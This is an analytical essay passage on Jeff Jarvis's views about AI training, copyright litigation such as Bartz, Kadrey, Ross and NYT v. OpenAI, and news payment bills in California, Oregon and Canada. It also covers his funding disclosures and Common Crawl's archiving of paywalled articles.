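Later, a chatbot gives a user the story word for word. The publishers would call this infringement. Jarvis says only that it is fair to discuss how a company acquired a work, and on what terms, when its product quotes copyrighted material from behind a paywall. This story has no paywall, so his exception doesn't clearly cover it. But his argument about learning doesn't justify reprinting a whole article, and copyright protects free articles too.

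Another user asks whether the county's water is safe. The chatbot finds the story on the web and summarises it, using a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Jarvis's comparison with radio suggests he would allow this, and under creditright the answer would name the station. The publishers would want payment. Coffey says AI summaries serve the same purpose as the articles they draw on and compete with them for the same audience.

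The summary could harm the station more than either of the other uses, because it gives people the findings within minutes of publication and leaves them little reason to visit the station's site. LeGeyt reports that an AI tool used a Southern California broadcaster's stories to answer questions, without credit or a link. He also says television stations spent an average of more than $3 million a year on news between 2013 and 2018. Jarvis has no good answer to who would pay for the three months. He welcomes AI devaluing "content" because he hopes journalists will come to see their work as a service to their communities. But the water investigation is already such a service, and the station still has to pay for it before anyone reads it.

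### Where the law stands in late 2026

Two federal judges in California ruled on generative AI, which produces new text or images, in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, William Alsup held that training a model on books was highly transformative and a fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the settlement won approval in July 2026. The settlement does not set a precedent on training.

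In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also found training transformative. He ruled for Meta because the authors suing it presented too little evidence of market harm, but he suggested that authors with better evidence would often win. The harm he had in mind was "market dilution", in which a model's output floods the market with competing works, even if it copies none of the originals.

The two judges disagreed about a comparison much like Jarvis's. Alsup likened training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write, which authors cannot prevent just because some of the children may become rivals. Chhabria rejected the comparison because one person with a model can produce countless competing works in very little time.

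The first appeals ruling on AI training, issued on 29 September 2026, concerned Ross Intelligence, which was building an AI search engine for court opinions to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and passages from opinions that answered it well or badly. They based many questions on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of points of law that its editors write. The trial court found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the Third Circuit upheld that judgment. It held that the use was not fair because Ross had aspired to compete directly and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

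The Ross ruling is awkward for Jarvis, who relies on separating training from output. Ross's product showed users only passages from court opinions, which are free of copyright, and never the headnotes. Ross still lost because of the copying it had done for training.

It is uncertain how far the ruling extends to chatbots, because Ross's system was not generative. Mills reads it as a rule that training is unfair wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, which is broader than the court's own summary of its reasons. Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance says in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling's reasoning threatens AI companies, while Authors Alliance calls the ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). The ruling does not bind the New York court hearing the Times's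 case.

That case was still waiting for a ruling on 2 November 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The claims by the Times and the other news publishers suing with it cover 10.8 million works. Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that training and live answers both serve the articles' original purpose of delivering news. They also say that OpenAI and Microsoft's own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalise.

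OpenAI answers that training was transformative and that its models rarely repeat articles. Its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That rate, about one in 830,000, makes Lynch's description of mashed-up copies look exaggerated, though it would still produce about 120 copies a day at a hundred million daily conversations. The count also leaves out close paraphrases, and many of the sampled conversations presumably had nothing to do with news.

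The Justice Department supports OpenAI on training, and MediaPost's *Newspapers* (2026) reports that the newspapers responded by accusing the White House of favouring AI at their expense. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief that supports neither side and makes a distinction similar to Jarvis's. The foundation considers the training probably fair, but not ChatGPT's practice of fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers.

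Publishers are becoming more combative. A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the Times, told the World News Media Congress in 2026 that journalists had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" in responding to AI companies' abuses (Reuters Institute, *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*). In September The Seattle Times and Newsday sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Werdmuller (2026), in *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated*, quotes the complaint, in which the newspapers call AI products "rapacious consumers" of human work. Jarvis had given publishers nearly the opposite advice, telling the Senate that they should use language models to let readers question their archives, and sell this as a benefit of subscribing.

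The rulings support Jarvis's claim that training a generative model is transformative, as both California judges agreed, but they do not support a general right to learn. Such a right would have protected Ross and ruled out the market-harm argument that Chhabria thought could decide many cases. Jarvis also told the Senate that he was delighted to find his own books in Books3, a data set of pirated books used to train language models. Under Alsup's ruling, other authors do not have to accept the pirating of their books.

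The size of the Anthropic settlement, which would have ruined most start-ups, gives some support to Jarvis's warning that licensing would favour rich companies. But his warning is an argument about policy, and the courts did not decide it in any of these rulings.

They also haven't decided whether a chatbot may summarise the water investigation. In Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts*, experts said publishers must show either that chatbots use their prose or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism. A summary in new words may contain only facts. The publishers reply that the company copies the article to produce the summary, and that this copying needs a licence too. That argument is now before the New York court.

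## The charge that he sides with technology platforms

Jarvis's positions on AI training and on news payment laws would both save technology companies money. Critics therefore accuse him of helping the platforms, whatever his reasons, or of holding his views because of their money.

Publishers' allies have mostly made these accusations in general terms. Brier Dudley runs a Seattle Times campaign to save the local press. In *Alarm raised about biased experts, plus the joy of journalism* (2024), he complained that academics and groups allied with technology companies fill hearings on payment laws, "with strings rarely disclosed or reported". He wrote this about three months after Jarvis testified in Sacramento, but did not name Jarvis.

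Jason Kint heads Digital Content Next, a trade group for online publishers. In *What AI reveals about premium content* (2025), he attacks Richard Gingras, Google's longtime head of news, for saying that serious news has almost no economic value. Matt Pearce, a former Los Angeles Times reporter and union leader, campaigned for the California bill that Jarvis opposed. In Talking Points Memo's *We Tried to Get Big Tech to Pay for Wrecking Journalism*, he says Google ran most of its lobbying money through "front groups". Neither article mentions Jarvis. The best evidence about Jarvis comes from his own disclosures.

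### Who paid for what

In a 2023 post about leaving CUNY, Jarvis wrote that he had helped raise about $53 million for the journalism school and its programmes. Donors included the Knight Foundation and Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist. Google supported the centre Jarvis directed, and he thanked his "friend" Richard Gingras for it. Facebook helped pay for the centre's News Integrity Initiative, according to his biography on the website of the debate organisation Open to Debate. Jarvis added that no technology company had paid him.

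That statement covers only his personal income. A director whose programmes depend on a donor has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if he never receives a fee.

In 2024 a foundation affiliated with the California Chamber of Commerce paid Jarvis to write a paper against the California Journalism Preservation Act. On the last page of the paper, *The California Journalism Preservation Act* (2024), Jarvis discloses the payment and the money he had raised from Facebook and Google, and says the foundation did not control the content. He also named the Chamber in an article for Nieman Lab (2024) and asked the foundation's president, Loren Kaye, why it had wanted the paper. Kaye said that access to news was "of deep interest to California businesses". Those businesses include Google and Meta, the bill's main targets.

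The Chamber then brought Jarvis to Sacramento to talk to legislative aides, as he reported in *This is no way to save the news*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, listed both his article and his paper in *What They Are Saying*, its sheet of criticisms of the bill. The sheet also quotes groups from across the political spectrum, and being quoted in it is not evidence that Jarvis worked with CCIA.

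His closest financial link to the platforms came in April 2025, when he testified against a similar bill in Oregon. Jarvis (2025) discloses in *Testimony on Senate Bill 686* that the Chamber of Progress covered his expenses for the trip. The Intercept (2022) calls that organisation "a Google and Meta trade group", and Jarvis had told Nieman Lab's readers that technology companies fund it. He repeated in Oregon that the companies had not paid him personally. This may well be true, but a group they fund paid for his trip to oppose a bill that would have cost two of them a lot of money.

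Dudley's complaint about hidden strings therefore mostly does not apply to Jarvis, though Jarvis's disclosures vary between articles. In *How To Save The News*, Jarvis (2024) mentions that Google and Meta supported training at his former school, but he links to his paper without saying who paid for it.

It is harder to show that money changed his mind. He was already recommending Google's methods to other businesses in 2009, and his case against payment laws rests on beliefs about links and copyright that he also applies to AI. The Chamber probably chose him because it could predict what he would write. But a sponsor can affect a debate without changing the writer's opinion, by paying for a long paper and a trip to the capitol that an opponent may not be able to afford. Pearce says he paid for his own trips to Sacramento.

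Jarvis is also stricter with publishers than with himself. He told Nieman Lab's readers that "journalists should not be lobbyists" and that government-mandated money from technology companies would leave newsrooms beholden to those companies and the government. Yet he called his own visits to legislators' offices a heartening exercise in democracy. He also praises the Google News Initiative, a programme of voluntary grants to newsrooms, and warned that Google might end it if the California bill passed. According to Pearce, Google reportedly made that threat to publishers who depended on the grants, so voluntary money can evidently make newsrooms beholden too.

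### How the California bill would have worked

Assembly member Buffy Wicks introduced the bill, and the state Assembly passed it in June 2023. It applied to platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States whose owner also had either a billion monthly users or more than $550 billion in annual sales or market value. In practice it covered Google and Meta, and possibly TikTok and Microsoft.

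Arbitration between the platforms and publishers would decide how much the platforms owed, with no upper limit. Each news organisation would receive a share based on how often its links appeared to users in California. To qualify, it needed revenue of at least $100,000 a year. The bill also forbade platforms from retaliating by dropping a publisher or moving it down the rankings.

Jarvis objected that paying publishers per link would reward clickbait, and that forcing platforms to carry news violated their freedom of speech. Legislators removed the first problem in 2024 by changing the formula so that platforms would pay for "accessing" news and publishers would receive money according to how many journalists they employed. Jarvis acknowledged that this was no longer an explicit link tax and began calling it "a tax on reading". The phrase is misleading, since readers would not have paid anything.

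Jarvis still objected to the newspapers' ownership after the change. Hedge funds and private equity firms controlled 18 of California's 25 largest newspapers, and he accused them of cutting newsrooms severely. The bill required publishers to spend part of the money on journalists (70%, according to Pearce), but Jarvis replied that money is fungible, so an owner could use the payment for salaries it would have paid anyway and keep what it saved.

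Dudley answers this in Local News Initiative's *Tech Giants Win Again* (2025), a column on the Oregon bill, which also based payments on the number of journalists. He concedes that such a law won't stop stingy chains from cutting costs, but says it gives them a powerful incentive to keep reporters. He is right that fungibility matters less under this formula, because an owner who dismisses a reporter also loses the payment for that reporter, though how much less depends on the size of the payment. The largest chains would still receive the most money, including those that had already cut their newsrooms.

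People with no apparent stake in the platforms' profits shared Jarvis's concern, so it was clearly possible to oppose the California and Oregon bills without wanting to protect Google. Free Press, a media-reform group, argued in *A California Bill Would Break the Open Internet & Harm Local News* against the California bill because it would reward the corporations and hedge funds that had damaged local news. Its analysis, which Jarvis cited, estimated that independent, nonprofit and ethnic media in California would receive much less than 2% of the fees. Free Press Action (2025), the group's advocacy arm, submitted testimony against the Oregon bill on the day Jarvis testified there.

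### Canada and the value of a link

Canada's Bill C-18 gave Jarvis his best evidence. After the country passed it, Meta removed all news from Facebook and Instagram there instead of paying. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. Jarvis's paper sets out what this meant for publishers, using estimates from Jeff Elgie, the founder of the local news company Village Media:

- about a third of Google's money would go to broadcasters, leaving C$67 million for print and digital publishers
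- about C$25 million of that would replace money Google already paid them through an earlier programme, so only C$42 million was new
- the industry lost C$25 million to C$30 million that Meta had been paying

By these figures, publishers gained roughly C$12 million to C$17 million, not counting the readers they lost. The public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada reported a 23% fall in traffic to its sites. Two analytics firms found no meaningful fall in Facebook use. Elgie said he would rather have the Facebook traffic back than the money.

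A critic of Jarvis might question Elgie's account, because Kint reports that Gingras now chairs Village Media and that Google presents the company to parliaments as a model. That is a reason to look for other evidence, but the analytics firms' findings do not depend on him.

John Maher, the president of The Oregonian and a supporter of payment laws, said in CJR's *Pioneering Payback* (2025) that the threatened loss of Facebook traffic was overblown because "in many cases, that traffic never comes through anyway". Jarvis's own paper supports Maher's point, reporting that Facebook's share of social media traffic to news sites fell from 50% to 33% in a year, after Meta gave news less prominence. But CJR also says that Meta's news ban in Canada hurt small outlets most, including French-language and Indigenous ones that relied on Facebook.

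Others thought legislators should not give in to a threat to remove news. Facebook had removed news in Australia in 2021 and restored it six days later, after an agreement with the government, so a country that held firm could get a deal. But Meta later let its Australian deals expire and kept news off its platforms in Canada, so by 2025 there was little reason to think it was bluffing.

Jarvis concluded more broadly from Canada that links are worth more to publishers than headlines are to platforms. Earlier cases support him. When Google News left Spain over a payment law, daily visits to Spanish news sites fell by 8% to 15%. The German publisher Axel Springer refused to let Google show extracts for free, but gave in after two weeks, having lost 40% of its visits from Google search.

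He is less careful when he estimates what links are worth. He multiplies Google's own figure of 24 billion clicks a month by the consultancy Deloitte's estimate of 5 to 7 cents a visit, and gets $14.4 billion to $20 billion a year. From this he suggests that a fair accounting might leave publishers owing the platforms. He goes through the assumptions behind a rival estimate, that Google owes US publishers $10 billion to $12 billion a year, and calls its reasoning absurd, but he does not examine Google's number in the same way.

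AI has also weakened the argument that platforms help publishers by linking to them. Maher searched Google for a story his newsroom had published about a sewer district and found an AI summary that left readers no reason to click. The studies Jarvis cites date from when a search result was mostly a headline, a line or two of text and a link. They show that publishers benefit when platforms send them readers, which matters less if the platform answers the question itself.

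### The public fund and the fate of both bills

Jarvis did not want to leave local news to the market. His preferred model was New Jersey's Civic Information Consortium, which gives grants for particular projects. State universities, the governor and the legislature appoint its board, and it can ask recipients to account for the money. He disclosed that he advised the university centre that houses the consortium. For California, he imagined a fund with contributions from Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, foundations, billionaires and the state.

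This would have been better designed to reach small and new publishers than either version of Wicks's bill. Its weakness is that nobody would have to contribute. Jarvis also opposed a rival California bill by Senator Steve Glazer, which would have taxed large platforms for collecting data for advertising and used the revenue to fund tax credits for employing journalists. He objected to taxing information and to making one industry pay for another's decline. So he was willing to accept the platforms' money, but opposed both California bills that would have forced them to pay.

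The outcome in California was close to what Jarvis had asked for. The Markup (2024) reported that legislators dropped Wicks's bill in August 2024 in exchange for a deal with Google. Pearce says that Governor Gavin Newsom was never going to sign either bill, and that Google had become the state's biggest lobbying spender, with $10.7 million in one quarter. According to CalMatters (2026), the deal called for California to put $70 million and Google $55 million into a fund for local news, and for Google to continue its existing grants of $10 million a year.

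In May 2025 Newsom cut the state's first-year contribution to $10 million and guaranteed nothing after that. Google matched the $10 million and offered no more, so its first payment was smaller than its lobbying bill for that one quarter. The fund has since recovered a little. *Governor Newsom announces $20 million in grant funding matched by Google* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) says the money extends the programme for two more years, with grants of up to $250,000 per newsroom.

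This history is the best argument against Jarvis's alternative. A fund that depends on goodwill and an annual budget can shrink as soon as the threat of a law is gone. Jarvis suggested that legislators could take credit for using their bills to bring the companies into negotiations, but he gave little thought to how they would keep them there.

Oregon's bill came closer to meeting his objections. Under it, Google and Meta would pay a combined $122 million a year, or else make individual deals or go to arbitration. Ninety percent of the money would go to newsrooms with at least $100,000 in revenue, based on how many journalists they employed, and the rest to a grant-making consortium modelled on New Jersey's. Jarvis noted that New Jersey's consortium relies first on state money. He also objected that the bill barred arbitrators from considering what links are worth to publishers, a reasonable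 complaint since the bill was meant to establish a fair price.

Senator Jeff Golden told opponents that nobody could be certain how the law would work, but that most of the state's struggling news outlets wanted it. Fifty-one newspapers had signed an editorial supporting it. Branden Andersen, who runs a one-person news site in Newberg, hoped for a grant and did not fear a ban by Meta. But he shared Jarvis's dislike of paying conglomerates that had "gutted" local media, and wanted the bill to favour local owners.

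The bill failed in the state Senate in June 2025 by 14 votes to 15, after one of its sponsors switched sides at the last minute to send it back to committee.

### Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a nonprofit foundation that copies web pages and gives the archive away. Researchers use the archive, and it has been a major source of training text for AI companies. Jarvis told the Senate in January 2024 that it held 250 billion pages and had contributed to 10,000 research papers. He was disturbed that The New York Times had demanded the removal of its content. Two weeks later, he and Jason Howell interviewed the foundation's director, Rich Skrenta, for *AI Positive* (2024), the first episode of their podcast AI Inside.

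That April, Jarvis and the Common Crawl Foundation held a conference at CUNY's journalism school on "AI and the Right to Learn on an Open Internet". The foundation describes it as an open dialogue, though its declared goal was to support a right to learn. Gingras spoke on a panel about risks to the open internet.

In November 2025 The Atlantic reported that the archive contained many paywalled news articles, and that the foundation had misled publishers who asked it to remove their work. Many news sites send the whole article to a reader's browser and then run code that hides it from non-subscribers. Common Crawl's software does not run that code, so it saves the full text. Kint, who recommended the investigation, accuses AI companies of "laundering" publishers' work through the archive.

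The foundation denied misleading publishers. It said its software collects only publicly accessible pages and does not log in to websites or try to evade their restrictions. This is compatible with The Atlantic's reporting on paywalls, because software can collect a subscriber-only article without logging in if the site sends the text to everyone. The foundation's explanation does not settle whether it told publishers the truth about deletion.

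Jarvis had defended the archive almost two years earlier as a record of the open web and a resource for scholars. That defence still applies to pages that publishers made free to read, but it applies less well to articles meant for subscribers, especially since he accepts that it is fair to ask how an AI company acquired paywalled work that its product quotes. The archive can also remain useful for research if the foundation removes articles at their publishers' request, although each removal leaves historians with a less complete record.

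### Where he opposes the companies

Jarvis calls the licensing deals that AI companies have signed with big publishers "pure lobbying". On this view, the companies are paying for political goodwill, and the money goes to the most influential publishers while small newsrooms get nothing. His criticism is some evidence against the charge that he sides with the companies, since the deals let them present themselves as partners of the press. But it also fits his belief that they should not have to pay for training.

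Jarvis has criticized OpenAI harshly, but it was not among the companies that he says supported his university work. His criticism of Google and Meta is better evidence of independence. He advised Google and Microsoft against connecting language models to search, and faulted AI companies for rushing out their products. He also hoped that California's politicians would press Meta to pay into a news fund and bring news back to Facebook and Instagram. But when legislators in California and Oregon tried to make Google and Meta pay, he testified against the bills.
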